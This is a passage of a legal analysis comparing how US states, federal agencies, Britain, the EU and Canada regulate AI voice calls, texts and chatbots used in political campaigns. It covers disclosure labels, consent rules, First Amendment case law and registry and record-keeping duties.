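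Text bots that write as the candidate are a closer case, since they impersonate a real person. But the candidate has usually approved the bot, and many of these laws focus on deception that harms a candidate. California's blocked law let candidates publish faked content of themselves if they labelled it.

### The laws that come closest

The Michigan Legislature's *Act No. 263* (2023) requires a disclosure in certain prerecorded telephone messages made with AI. If a message is "generated in whole or substantially by artificial intelligence" and expressly urges people to vote for or against a candidate or ballot question, it must include the sentence, "This message was generated in whole or substantially by artificial intelligence." A knowing violation is a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, up to 93 days in jail, or both.

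The word "prerecorded" limits the rule. It covers a cloned voice reading a script but probably not a conversation with Ashley, which composed its sentences during the call. The rule might cover software that picks recorded clips in reply to what the voter says, because the FCC treats such calls as prerecorded.

Another section of the Michigan act requires a label on paid political advertisements that contain AI-generated images, audio or video, even if they depict nothing false. The state could argue that a campaign that hires a company to make AI calls is paying for advertising. But the campaign seems to have the better argument, which is that the legislature dealt with telephone messages separately and chose to cover only prerecorded ones.

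Wisconsin's and Utah's laws may come closer to covering AI phone calls, though neither mentions telephones. Wisconsin Legislature's *2023 Wisconsin Act 123* (2024) defines synthetic media as audio or video "substantially produced in whole or in part by means of generative artificial intelligence". Ashley's voice fits that definition even though it imitates nobody. A political audio communication that contains such material must include the words "Contains content generated by AI" at the beginning and end. The AI rule is attached to the state's older rule about identifying who paid for a communication, so whether a phone call counts depends on that older rule.

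Utah Legislature's *Disclosure of synthetic media* (2024) requires the same label but uses a simpler test. It applies to an audio communication that is intended to influence a vote and that a campaign committee, party or similar group pays for. Under that wording, a call from Ashley to a voter in Salt Lake City would need the label, even if the voter had consented to the call. A person can sue to enforce the rule, and the court may impose up to $1,000 per violation.

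Both states' laws fit conversations poorly because they assume that a communication has a fixed end. If a voter hangs up early, the software never reaches its closing words. A sensible court would probably accept a label at the start of the call, but neither law provides for this.

Utah's law also requires audio published online to carry embedded information about who made it and how AI was used. This requirement could affect a talking chatbot on a website, such as Dean.Bot, which telephone law does not cover.

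None of the three laws applies to a plain written message. When Convos texted Wisconsin voters in 2026, the state's AI label law did not require it to disclose that software wrote the replies. For a call or text to someone who hasn't asked for it, the position is roughly this:

| State | Recording made with AI | AI conversation by phone | Written text from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Label, if it expressly urges a vote | Probably no label | No label |
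| Wisconsin | Label, if the attribution rule covers calls | Same as a recording | No label |
| Utah | Label | Probably a label | No label |

North Dakota may be the exception for texts, if its rule on disclosing virtual assistants works as Javaid describes. WashU Law's *Political Media*, a guide to state legislation, lists an AI disclaimer law there. It also describes California's AB 2355, which requires political committees to label ads "generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence". It is hard to say whether one person's conversation with a chatbot counts as an "ad". California's better-known bot law applies only when there is intent to deceive.

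Even where these laws apply, they only require a label and don't give voters a right to refuse the call or end the exchange. New Hampshire General Court's *Prerecorded Political Messages* (2003) goes further. It forbids sending prerecorded political messages to any number on the federal do-not-call list, even though federal law lets campaigns call those numbers. Voters can sue for at least $1,000, and the League of Women Voters' case against Kramer relied partly on this law. But it too covers only prerecorded messages, and it may be unconstitutional because it singles out political messages.

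### Two federal attempts

In 2023 Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, to write a rule on deceptive AI in campaigns. The FEC declined in September 2024 and instead issued an interpretation, explaining that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applies whatever technology someone uses.

That ban is narrow. It forbids candidates and their employees or agents from fraudulently claiming to speak for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. A separate part covers anyone who poses as a candidate or party to raise money. Kramer said he acted alone, so the first part would have applied only if the FEC could show he was working for a rival. Ashley spoke for the campaign that was paying for it, and that isn't misrepresentation even if voters mistake the voice for a person's.

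In July 2024, a few weeks before it proposed its rules for AI calls, the FCC proposed requiring radio and television stations, along with cable and satellite companies, to ask political advertisers whether their ads contained AI-generated content. If an ad did, the station or company would have had to announce this on air and record it in its public files. The proposed definition of AI-generated content was broader than those in most state laws because it included AI voices that merely sound human. The rule would have covered a radio ad read by Ashley, but not Ashley's phone calls to voters.

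Sean Cooksey, then the FEC's Republican chairman, objected that Congress had given the job of regulating campaign disclosures to the FEC, not the FCC. Brendan Carr objected on similar grounds when he voted against the proposal. He also complained that the same ad would carry a warning on television but not online, where the FCC has no comparable power. The FCC's supporters pointed to its long-standing authority to make broadcasters identify who paid for an ad. That authority does not obviously extend to the software used to make the ad, so the objection to the FCC's jurisdiction had some merit.

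The FCC does not appear to have adopted the rule. As of June 2026, federal law still did not regulate AI imitations in political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a law firm's guide for advertisers.

### What courts did with political robocall bans

Any rule on AI canvassing must comply with the First Amendment, and the closest precedents concern older technology. In 2010, Robert Cahaly, a Republican consultant, was responsible for automated calls in South Carolina that asked voters whether their local Democratic candidate should invite Nancy Pelosi to campaign. Police arrested him under a state law that restricted robocalls for consumer sales or "of a political nature". Prosecutors dropped the charges, and Cahaly sued.

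In *Cahaly v. LaRosa* (2015), the federal appeals court for the Carolinas and neighbouring states struck down South Carolina's robocall law. Because the law restricted calls based on their subject, the court applied strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. The state had to show that the law served a compelling interest and restricted no more speech than necessary. The court assumed that protecting privacy at home was a compelling interest. The law still failed because the state could have limited calling hours, made callers identify themselves or used do-not-call lists instead, and because the law allowed unlimited robocalls on other subjects.

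Montana had a similar law, which restricted automated calls for several purposes, including promoting a political campaign, unless a live operator first got permission to play the recording. In *Victory Processing v. Fox* (2019), the Ninth Circuit accepted that privacy was a compelling interest but struck down the political provision. The court found that Montana had not shown that recordings about candidates disturbed people more than recordings on subjects the law did not restrict. It was also concerned that the ban would most hurt candidates with little money, who have fewer other ways to reach voters.

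Indiana's robocall law survived a free-speech challenge because it did not mention politics. It required consent for almost any automated call that played a recording, with exceptions for schools calling families, employers calling staff and businesses calling existing customers. Patriotic Veterans, a nonprofit that wanted to send political messages to veterans, challenged the law. In *Patriotic Veterans v. Indiana* (2013), the Seventh Circuit held that the TCPA did not override the state law. In *Patriotic Veterans v. Zoeller* (2017), the same court rejected the free-speech challenge.

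Patriotic Veterans argued that the law's exceptions favoured some messages over others. Judge Frank Easterbrook replied that the exceptions depended on the relationship between the caller and the person called. A school could phone a parent, but it had no special permission to phone strangers about education. The law therefore had to meet only the easier test for rules on the time, place and manner of speech, and the court thought that protecting people's peace and quiet was enough to justify it. The group could still use live callers, post letters or buy advertisements.

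The Supreme Court applied the same distinction to the TCPA in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020). In 2015 Congress had allowed robocalls to mobile phones without consent if they were made to collect debts owed to or guaranteed by the federal government. The consultants argued that the law discriminated by content because it let debt collectors call but not candidates, and that the whole restriction should therefore be struck down. Six justices agreed that the exception was unconstitutional, but seven thought the right remedy was to remove the exception and keep the restriction. Justice Gorsuch objected that the consultants had proved a violation of their rights but still could not make their calls.

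These four disputes suggest that a state law is much more likely to survive a free-speech challenge if it limits how callers reach people than if it limits what they say about politics. New Hampshire's do-not-call rule for political recordings is the more vulnerable kind because it depends on a call's content. A campaign sued under it could argue that the rule blocks a candidate's recording but allows a charity's, much as South Carolina's law did.

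### How the AI election laws have fared

California's AB 2839 restricted deceptive AI content about candidates and elections in the 120 days before a vote. Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, sued over the law within minutes of the governor signing it, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. Kohls had used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice in a mock campaign video labelled as parody.

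In August 2025, Judge John Mendez held in *Kohls v. Bonta* that the California law regulated speech by its content and failed strict scrutiny. He accepted that deepfakes could threaten elections, but found that the state had resorted to censorship when it could have relied on fact-checking and replies from other speakers. He also found the law too vague, partly because the state itself could not say whether Kohls's video broke it.

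California argued that speakers could add a disclaimer. Judge Mendez answered that this would "kill the joke", and the required label was too large to fit on some of Kohls's videos. His preliminary order in October 2024 blocked most of the law but left in place a requirement that audio-only material include a spoken disclosure. By August 2025, he had concluded that no part of the law could remain in force without the rest.

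A companion law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to remove deceptive election content. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Judge Mendez struck it down for a different reason, finding that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025, and both sides had filed briefs by March 2026. The arguments that the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute describes concern AB 2655, so the appeal may not decide whether the restriction on speakers was constitutional.

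A court struck down Hawaii's law on 30 January 2026, three days before its restrictions were due to start for that year's elections. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and a local activist, Dawn O'Brien, had challenged it. O'Brien wanted to text people an AI image of Donald Trump endorsing the state's Democratic governor. Such laws could apply to texts, since Hawaii's defined distribution as conveying information "by any means". It required audio messages to carry a label at the beginning and end, and edited material also had to cite the originals.

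The Montana case began with printed mailers from Accountability in State Government, former legislator Dan Bartel's group. The mailers used AI images of Republican politicians holding pride flags to criticise bills the politicians had supported. Another image showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a petrol pump, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026). Some of the targets filed complaints, which the state's election regulator dismissed on 20 August because it considered the mailers satire, but Judge Susan Watters heard the group's challenge the next morning.

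On 16 September Judge Watters found that Bartel would probably win. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock* that the law covered synthetic media made "with the intent to injure the reputation" of a candidate or party. That wording makes the law look biased against critics, because a fake that flattered a candidate would not meet that part of the definition. Lutey (2026) explains in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* that the order protects Bartel and the group, so the state can apparently still enforce the law against others. The order is therefore narrower than some headlines suggested.

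Minnesota's ban has lasted longer. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged it in 2024, but a federal judge refused to block it in January 2025. The judge found that Kohls's labelled parodies were not at risk under the ban and that Franson had waited too long to ask for urgent relief. The ruling did not decide whether the ban violates free-speech rights.

All three successful challenges came from states in the Ninth Circuit, and two involved the same legal group, so they are limited evidence. They still fit the pattern of the robocall cases, since each state restricted material because of what it depicted about politics and lost. Older federal appeals court decisions also support these rulings, having struck down Minnesota's law against false campaign statements in 2014 and Ohio's in 2016.

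States have more freedom to punish lies about voting itself. In a 2018 case about clothing at polling places, the Supreme Court remarked that a state may forbid messages meant to mislead people about voting requirements and procedures. Kramer's suggestion that voting in the primary would use up a person's vote for November might well be such a message. A ban on such messages could apply equally to a person, a recording and conversational AI.

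### Would a consent rule for AI canvassing survive?

If a state required consent before conversational AI phones a voter, but only for calls about candidates and ballot questions, the rule would closely resemble the laws that failed in South Carolina and Montana. The state would have to explain why the rule did not cover calls from the same software to the same person about car insurance.

A rule covering all unsolicited calls with software-generated voices, whatever their subject, would have a much better chance of surviving a free-speech challenge. It would resemble Indiana's law and leave campaigns free to use volunteers, letters, advertisements and their own websites. The legislature could exempt calls to people who already deal with the caller, as Indiana did. Exempting calls on favoured subjects would be riskier after *Barr*, and the FCC exemption that Club for Growth has requested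 for political calls alone could face the same objection.

The campaign's best reply would be that Indiana regulated recordings, and that software that can converse may be less of a nuisance than a recording. Such software may also be the only affordable way for a candidate with no money and few volunteers to talk to thousands of voters. These are reasonable arguments for a different policy, but they don't make the rule depend on content, and a call interrupts people at home whether a person or software is calling.

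It could be a serious mistake for a state legislature to justify a law by citing the experiments in which AI moved people's opinions further than skilled human persuaders did, because the Supreme Court held in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that the government may not suppress speech out of fear that it will persuade people. A judge can also treat a neutrally worded law as content-based if its real purpose is to weaken a message. Evidence about the number of calls, or about people's inability to avoid them, would help the state more.

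The privacy argument would also be weaker for messages other than phone calls. A text interrupts people less than a call, although the Ninth Circuit compared the two in *Howard*. A chatbot on a campaign's website interrupts nobody, because the voter chose to open it, so the privacy argument has little support there.

Requiring the software to say that it is AI might be easier to defend than requiring consent. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld disclaimer requirements for political advertisements by eight votes to one. A short spoken sentence is a lighter burden than California's oversized label, and it would not spoil a sincere canvassing call the way a label can spoil a parody. Opponents could cite the sales experiment in which early disclosure sharply reduced purchases. They could argue that a label is close to a ban if it makes most people hang up, and the state would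 reply that listeners are entitled to do so.

One of the reasons California lost is also weaker for private calls. Judge Mendez thought fact-checkers and opponents could answer a deepfake. That works well enough for a video that millions of people can watch, but they don't hear what an AI caller tells one voter, so they can't correct it. This could support a disclosure rule, or perhaps a duty to keep recordings, but it probably wouldn't justify letting officials decide which political arguments software may make.

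### Could the federal government override these laws?

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The National Conference of State Legislatures summarises the ban as prohibiting state laws "limiting, restricting or regulating" AI models, with an exception for laws that make AI easier to deploy. Public Citizen warned that it would undo the states' work on election deepfakes. The Senate removed the ban from the bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

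It is uncertain whether the ban would have covered these laws. A state could argue that a label requirement for campaign ads regulates the advertiser, not the AI model. But the House text also mentioned AI systems, and a rule that applies only when a campaign uses AI restricts the use of those systems. The text exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties, which would have had some odd results. Michigan's rule on recorded phone messages might have survived because breaking it is a misdemeanour, while the label rules in Wisconsin and Utah, which carry only civil penalties, would have been at greater risk.

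In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including those that might unconstitutionally force companies using AI to disclose information. A law requiring AI callers to carry a label could fit that description. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade a judge, as satirists and activists have already done.

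The order also called for legislation to override conflicting state laws. The exceptions it listed covered subjects such as child safety, but not elections. Congress does not appear to have passed such a law by early December 2026, and its priorities may change. Axios reported that House Democrats planned to push a bill on election deepfakes in 2027 if they regained the majority, which they did in November.

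A state that wanted its rule to last could leave out the word AI. A law requiring consent for any call in which no live person speaks would cover Ashley, Kramer's recording and an insurance advertisement. The House's 2025 text exempted general laws that treated AI and comparable technology the same way, so it would probably have exempted this one. The TCPA lets states regulate automated calls within their borders more strictly than federal law does, and Indiana's law has already survived a First Amendment challenge.

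## Rules in Britain, the European Union and Canada

Britain requires consent for automated marketing calls, and its regulator counts asking for a vote as marketing. The rule doesn't mention AI, and an American state could pass one much like it. The European Union has a similar rule on calls, and since August 2026 it has also required chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Canada doesn't require consent for automated calls that ask for votes, but campaigns must register and keep recordings.

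### Why Britain treats a request for a vote as marketing

Before the 2005 general election, the Scottish National Party (SNP) used an automated system to play voters a 35-second recording of the actor Sean Connery asking for their support. A second voice then told them to press one for more information, or two if they intended to vote for the party. The Information Tribunal's *Scottish National Party v The Information Commissioner* (2006) records 148,972 of these calls over six days, about a third of them to people the party already knew were supporters.

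The Information Commissioner, who enforces Britain's privacy rules, ordered the party to stop making such calls without consent. The party appealed. It accepted that the calls were automated and recorded, so the only question of interpretation was whether they were "direct marketing". British law defined the term as communicating "any advertising or marketing material which is directed to particular individuals".

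The SNP pointed out that the preamble to the EU directive behind the British rule referred to "commercial communications" and to customers, which parties don't have. It also argued that Parliament would need clearer words to restrict political speech. The Commissioner replied that an earlier directive had mentioned marketing by associations "of a political nature", and that an unwanted automated call is just as intrusive when it comes from a party.

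The tribunal sided with the Commissioner. It was concerned that the SNP's reading would free parties and charities from all the other marketing rules. It also took the party's avoidance of numbers on the Telephone Preference Service (TPS), Britain's do-not-call register, as a sign that the party accepted part of the rules. This is weak evidence, because a party might skip those numbers to avoid annoying people. On free speech, the tribunal said the rule limited only the method of communication, not its content, which is close to the reasoning used to uphold Indiana's robocall law.

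The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) still holds, in its campaign guidance, that the "vast majority" of political messages directed to particular people are direct marketing. Genuine opinion research doesn't count as direct marketing, but a party can't avoid the rules by adding a few questions to a campaign message. In 2008 the Liberal Democrats called 250,000 homes with a recording of their leader, Nick Clegg, followed by questions that people answered on their keypads. The party described this as market research, but the Commissioner ruled it unlawful marketing, according to Daily Research News Online's *Lib Dem Calls were Not MR, Not Lawful* (2008).

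The classification also affects human callers. A British volunteer may not phone a number on the TPS to ask for a vote unless the person has agreed to such calls. The American do-not-call registry does not apply to campaigns, because they are not selling anything.

### Whether generated speech is "recorded matter"

Regulation 19 of *The Privacy and Electronic Communications (EC Directive) Regulations 2003* (2003) restricts "communications comprising recorded matter" that a caller sends through an automated calling system for direct marketing. It covers systems that can call a series of numbers by following stored instructions and transmit "sounds which are not live speech". The system doesn't need a random number generator, so one that dials a list of voters qualifies.

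A caller like Ashley probably doesn't produce live speech. ICO's *What are live direct marketing calls?* defines a live call as one in which "a live person is speaking". The FCC used similar reasoning when it ruled that AI voices are artificial. A campaign could argue that speech is live if the software composes it during the call, as a broadcast is live if it goes out as it happens, but the ICO's definition seems the more natural meaning here.

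"Recorded matter" is a harder test for the regulator to meet, because Ashley composed its replies during the call. If all speech that isn't live counted as recorded, the word "recorded" would add little to the regulation. The ICO's guidance describes automated calls as ones that play a recorded message. An AI conversation fits neither of the guidance's categories, because no person is speaking and no recording is playing.

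The ICO's best answer would probably rest on the rule's purpose. It says it interprets the regulations in line with their aim of protecting people's privacy, and the EU directive they implemented does not require a recording. Since Brexit, British courts no longer have the same duty to read such regulations in line with EU law, although they can still consider the regulations' purpose. The ICO could also argue that a greeting the software plays word for word on every call is recorded matter, even if the rest of the call is not. A campaign could avoid that argument by having the software generate a new greeting each time.

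The law firm SMB raises the question of whether regulation 19 covers these calls in *Hello, is it generative voice AI you're looking for*, but no court or tribunal appears to have decided it. If regulation 19 does not cover them, the ordinary rule on unsolicited marketing calls probably does. A campaign could then use AI to call people who were not registered with the Telephone Preference Service (TPS), without their consent, until they asked the campaign to stop.

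The closest cases involve what the ICO calls avatar software, which works much like the soundboard systems in the American cases. Call agents abroad played clips recorded by voice actors, so people thought they were talking to "Jo, Helen or Ian" from Britain. The ICO's *Warning over robo calls as energy firms fined half a million pounds* (2025) announced fines of £300,000 for Home Improvement Marketing and £250,000 for Green Spark Energy. The ICO counted about 2.4 million calls by Home Improvement Marketing and 9.6 million by Green Spark Energy.

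The ICO's *Home Improvement Marketing Ltd monetary penalty notice* (2025) applies regulation 19 even though one complainant said the software responded to people's answers, so an interactive call can count as automated. But the calls used clips that were plainly recorded matter, and the company never responded to the ICO's provisional findings, so nobody argued against applying the regulation.

In July 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined two more companies a total of £370,000. *Two home improvement companies fined £370,000 for nuisance calls targeting vulnerable people* (ICO, 2026) reports that one made 575,000 calls to numbers registered with the Telephone Preference Service, often using avatar software. If a company uses conversational AI, calls to registered numbers may be easier to pursue because the ICO would not have to show that the calls played recorded material.

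The ICO tells people to listen for pauses, repetitive answers and a conversation that keeps returning to a script, which are signs of a person choosing from a limited set of clips. Software that can answer an unexpected question about school funding would show fewer of these signs, so people would be less likely to recognise the call as automated and report it.

### Consent, texts and penalties in Britain

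When regulation 19 applies, the person must have agreed specifically to automated calls from that organisation, not just given general permission to call. The campaign must have made clear that the calls would be automated. The same rule covers landlines and mobile phones, and it does not allow even a few political calls without consent. The call must also give the organisation's name and either an address or a freephone number. These rules do not expressly require the voice to say that it is AI.

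The difference from American law is greater for texts. British rules on "electronic mail" cover emails, texts, voicemails and direct messages on social media. A campaign needs the person's specific consent to send any of these as marketing, whatever equipment it uses and whether or not a volunteer sends the message. Businesses may message existing customers about similar products without asking again, but the ICO says this exception does not apply to political campaigning.

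A British campaign that used AI to text a million people on a voter list would need consent from each of them, whereas a campaign in the United States would probably not need any consent under the TCPA. The British rule would also apply if the campaign used WhatsApp instead of ordinary texts.

Voters can object to direct marketing under data protection law, and campaigns cannot refuse. The ICO says an objection can be spoken or written, and that campaigns need a way to recognise and record it. If a voter tells the software "don't contact me again" halfway through an argument, the campaign must act on it. In the United States, the FCC's new opt-out rule would let some campaigns ignore the same request.

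A chatbot on a campaign's website falls outside the rules on unsolicited calls and messages because the voter opens it, but data protection law still applies. That law gives special protection to data about political opinions. GDPRLocal's *Political Campaigning and GDPR Lawful Bases, Voter Data and Political Ads* summarises the ICO's view that most campaigners should not use such data to target people without their explicit consent, although registered parties have a narrow exception. A ten-minute chat may reveal a great deal about a voter's opinions, so the data the campaign keeps could matter as much as the chatbot's replies.

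The ICO can now fine anyone who breaks the electronic marketing rules up to £17.5 million or 4% of global turnover, according to ICO's *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026). Until recently, the maximum was £500,000. Against political parties, the ICO has mostly used enforcement notices, which order them to stop. By the time complaints about similar calls led to action in 2010, Labour had already agreed to stop playing voters a recording of the actress Liz Dawn and had called about 495,000 people with another of her messages, Data Protector (2010) reports.

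A voter who suffers damage can sue for compensation, but the rules set no fixed sum per call. Most people could not show much damage from one unwanted conversation, so enforcement depends largely on the ICO. The ICO may find political parties easier to deal with than the home improvement companies, since a party can't easily dissolve and start again under another name.

### The European Union's rule on automated calls

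Regulation 19 implements Article 13 of the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 EU law that member states put into effect through their own legislation. Article 13 requires prior consent for direct marketing by automated calling systems "without human intervention". A 2009 amendment widened this to automated calling and communication systems.

This wording suits conversational AI much better than Britain's does, because it depends on whether a person is involved, not on whether generated speech is a recording. Ashley spoke to voters by itself, so its calls would seem to be covered. A call that a volunteer opened before handing over to the software would be harder to classify. Article 13 also requires consent for marketing by electronic mail, which includes texts.

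The main uncertainty is whether a request for a vote is direct marketing. The directive does not define the term. In 2004 a working party of EU data protection regulators said that Article 13 covered promotion by charities and political organisations, and gave fundraising as an example. The Commissioner's lawyer pointed out in the SNP case that giving one example doesn't exclude others. But if the working party had meant to include every political message, it could have chosen a clearer example.

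The EU's Court of Justice has since given campaigns a better argument. In a 2021 case about advertisements in people's email inboxes, the court asked whether a message had a commercial purpose and addressed a consumer directly. A request for a vote would fail the first part of that test. But the case did not involve politics, so the court had no reason to consider whether parties should be covered.

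The European Commission tried to settle the question in 2017 by proposing a regulation to replace the directive. Under the proposal's preamble, direct marketing included messages that political parties send to promote themselves. In 2025, after years of deadlock, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. For now, whether an AI caller needs consent to ask for a vote depends on each country's law and how it is interpreted there.

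### The AI Act and a campaign's chatbot

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies whether or not a call counts as marketing. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. People must be told this clearly, no later than the first interaction. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying a separate duty to mark AI-generated content for existing systems, but it proposed no delay to the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI.

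The duty covers phone calls, texts and website chatbots, no matter who starts the conversation, so Dean.Bot would have had to disclose that it was AI.

A provider is whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A political party that builds a chatbot on a commercial language model and runs it as the party's assistant would seem to be a provider, even though another company made the model. If the party uses a vendor's finished product under the vendor's name, the vendor has the duty. This division could cause disputes when a campaign finds a way to turn off the disclosure in a vendor's system.

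Disclosure is not required when the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably observant person in the circumstances. A website chat box labelled "virtual assistant" might qualify for this exception. A text bot that writes as the candidate, or a voice that sounds as natural as a volunteer's, almost certainly would not. Ashley's opening sentence would meet the disclosure requirement. For most organisations, the maximum fine is the higher of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the Act does not entitle voters to a fixed payment if a campaign fails to disclose.

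The Act may impose duties beyond disclosure on providers of these systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI intended to influence how people vote, but not tools that only help organise a campaign behind the scenes. A chatbot built to persuade voters appears to be covered. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep automatic logs and allow human oversight, which is far more than any American rule requires of campaign software. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

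### The EU's political advertising rules

The EU also adopted a regulation on political advertising in 2024, and most of it has applied since 10 October 2025. Its definition of political advertising includes messages that a party produces itself, in any medium, if they are designed to influence a vote. A chatbot's argument for a candidate could therefore count as political advertising.

The labelling rules are narrower than the definition. They require those who publish political advertising as a service to identify it as such, name the sponsor and say which election it concerns. These duties would probably apply to a company that a campaign pays to send AI messages to voters, but probably not to a party that runs a chatbot on its own website without paying anyone to distribute it. The label identifies who is behind a message, whereas Article 50 requires that people be told they are talking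 to software.

The regulation's limits on targeting could apply to the party's own chatbot. A campaign may use personal data to choose who sees an online political ad only if it collected the data from that person and has their explicit consent to use it for political advertising. It may not build profiles from sensitive data such as political opinions or ethnicity. A bot that opened with an argument chosen using a purchased voter profile would break these rules.

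The rule is less clear when a voter types "I'm worried about my pension" and the bot replies with the party's pension policy. The bot has used personal information to choose a political message, but it has also just answered the voter. If that counted as forbidden targeting, a useful chatbot would be almost impossible, so regulators will probably read the rule more narrowly. The rule covers only online advertising, so it would not obviously apply to a phone call.

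### Canada's Voter Contact Registry

During Canada's 2011 federal election, voters reported calls from people and machines claiming to represent Elections Canada, the agency that runs federal elections. The callers falsely told them that their polling place had moved. The Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), which regulates the phone networks, reports in *Voter Contact Registry* (2016) that Elections Canada received more than 40,000 messages and complaints about automated calls. Parliament responded in 2014 with a law that created the Voter Contact Registry, which the CRTC runs.

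The registry is meant to show who is calling voters, and it doesn't give them a way to refuse calls. Callers who have to register must do so within 48 hours of the first call in an election period, and most must provide identification. The CRTC publishes the registrations within 30 days after polling day.

Whether a caller has to register depends on who makes the calls and whether a person is speaking:

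| Who makes the calls | Live calls | Automated calls |
|---|---|---|
| A calling company hired by a campaign or group | The company and its client register | The company and its client register |
| A party or candidate, using its own staff or volunteers | No registration | Registration |
| An outside corporation or group, using its own staff | Registration | Registration |
| An individual acting alone | No registration | Registration |

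An AI caller would almost certainly count as automated in Canada. The CRTC's *How to contact Canadians the right way* defines an automatic dialing-announcing device as equipment that can "store or produce" telephone numbers and deliver a "pre-recorded or synthesized voice message". The word "synthesized" covers generated speech, so the British problem with recordings doesn't arise. The definition doesn't require a number generator, so equipment that dials from a stored list of voters qualifies. A party that replaced its volunteers with Ashley would have to register even if it ran the software itself.

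A campaign could still argue that a conversation is not a "message", as American defendants have argued about landline calls. In a consultation that opened on 11 June 2026, CRTC (2026) asked the related question of whether a nearly identical definition in its general calling rules was sufficient to capture AI voices. A campaign's lawyer would cite that question, although asking it does not mean the CRTC thinks the answer is no.

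Canada's record-keeping rules were written for messages that stay the same from one call to the next. The *Canada Elections Act* (2000) requires a calling company to keep each unique script for live calls, a recording of each unique message for automated calls, the dates it used them, and every number it called. It must keep these records for three years after the election period. Its clients, and anyone who makes automated calls in-house, must keep the same records for one year.

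Ashley might say something different to each of 40,000 voters. Read literally, the Act would require the campaign to keep a recording of what the software said to every one of them. Those recordings would preserve evidence of any false claims, but they would also form a large archive that might reveal voters' opinions, even if it held only the software's half of each conversation. A campaign would probably say that keeping the standard greeting was enough, but an investigator would learn very little from it.

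Canada's general rules let a campaign call mobile phones and landlines with an automated voice to ask for votes without the voter's consent. They set no limit like the American one of three calls in 30 days. The caller must begin by saying who is responsible for the call, why they are calling and how to contact them. If the message lasts longer than 60 seconds, the caller must repeat this information at the end. Calls are allowed from 9 a.m. to 9:30 p.m. on weekdays, with shorter hours at weekends.

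However, an automated call that asks for a donation needs the person's express consent. If Ashley discussed taxes for five minutes and then asked for $20 without that consent, the request could make the whole call unlawful.

The 2026 consultation also asked whether telemarketers should have to disclose that a voice is artificial. The CRTC's definition of telemarketing covers selling and asking for money, so a disclosure rule limited to telemarketers would apply to an AI fundraiser but not to an AI that only asked for votes. Texts are mostly outside the Canadian rules. The registry covers voice calls, and the anti-spam law covers commercial messages, so a campaign could apparently use software to text voters asking for their support without registering or getting their consent.

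The CRTC can fine individuals up to C$1,500 and corporations up to C$15,000 per violation, and each day of non-compliance may count as a separate violation. It has often used milder measures. After the 2019 federal election it cited 46 people and organisations for failing to comply with the registry, compared with just over 1,400 registrations, according to Mondaq's *Technology, Media and Telecommunications Bulletin*. A citation alleges a violation and sets out how to correct it, but is not a fine. For four by-elections in 2024–25, the CRTC's *Taking Action to Help Promote Compliance* reports 14 investigations and one warning letter.

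Those figures suggest that the CRTC checks whether callers register, but they don't show how many callers it missed. Someone planning to send voters to the wrong polling place is unlikely to register, so the registry is probably more useful for holding legitimate campaigns to account than for catching people like Steve Kramer.

### How the four systems compare

Suppose the campaign that used conversational AI to call 40,000 mobile phones and 10,000 landlines without consent made the same calls elsewhere. In Britain, every call would be unlawful if regulation 19 covers generated speech. If it doesn't, the campaign would mainly have to avoid numbers registered with the Telephone Preference Service and people who had already objected. In the EU, whether the calls were lawful would depend on the country, but the software would have to disclose that it was AI. In Canada, the calls could be lawful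 if the campaign registered, identified itself and kept to the permitted hours.

| | United States | Britain | European Union | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI voice asks for a vote | Consent for mobiles; three calls in 30 days to landlines without it | Consent, if generated speech is "recorded matter" | Consent, if national law treats it as marketing | No consent |
| AI texts a voter list | Usually no consent | Consent | Consent, if national law treats it as marketing | No consent |
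| Software must disclose that it is AI | No general federal rule | No specific rule | Yes, unless obvious | No specific rule |
| Campaign must register AI calls | No federal rule | No | No general call registry | Yes, in federal elections |
| Fixed damages for an unlawful AI call | $500, or up to $1,500 if willful | None | None under these EU laws | None under these rules |

American law gives voters one important advantage, the right to sue for fixed damages over an unlawful AI call to a mobile phone. British and Canadian voters normally have to complain to the authorities and hope they act. The FCC has also said explicitly that calls using AI voices need consent, while the ICO's published description of automated calls still refers to recordings.

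The British, EU and Canadian rules cover more of what happens outside a phone call than American law does. Britain's consent rule covers both texts and WhatsApp messages, and the EU's disclosure rule applies even on a website the voter chose to visit. The records Canada requires could show what an AI caller told people. An American legislature could adopt the EU's disclosure rule or Canada's record-keeping rule without Britain's broad definition of marketing, which would probably be much harder to defend under the First Amendment.
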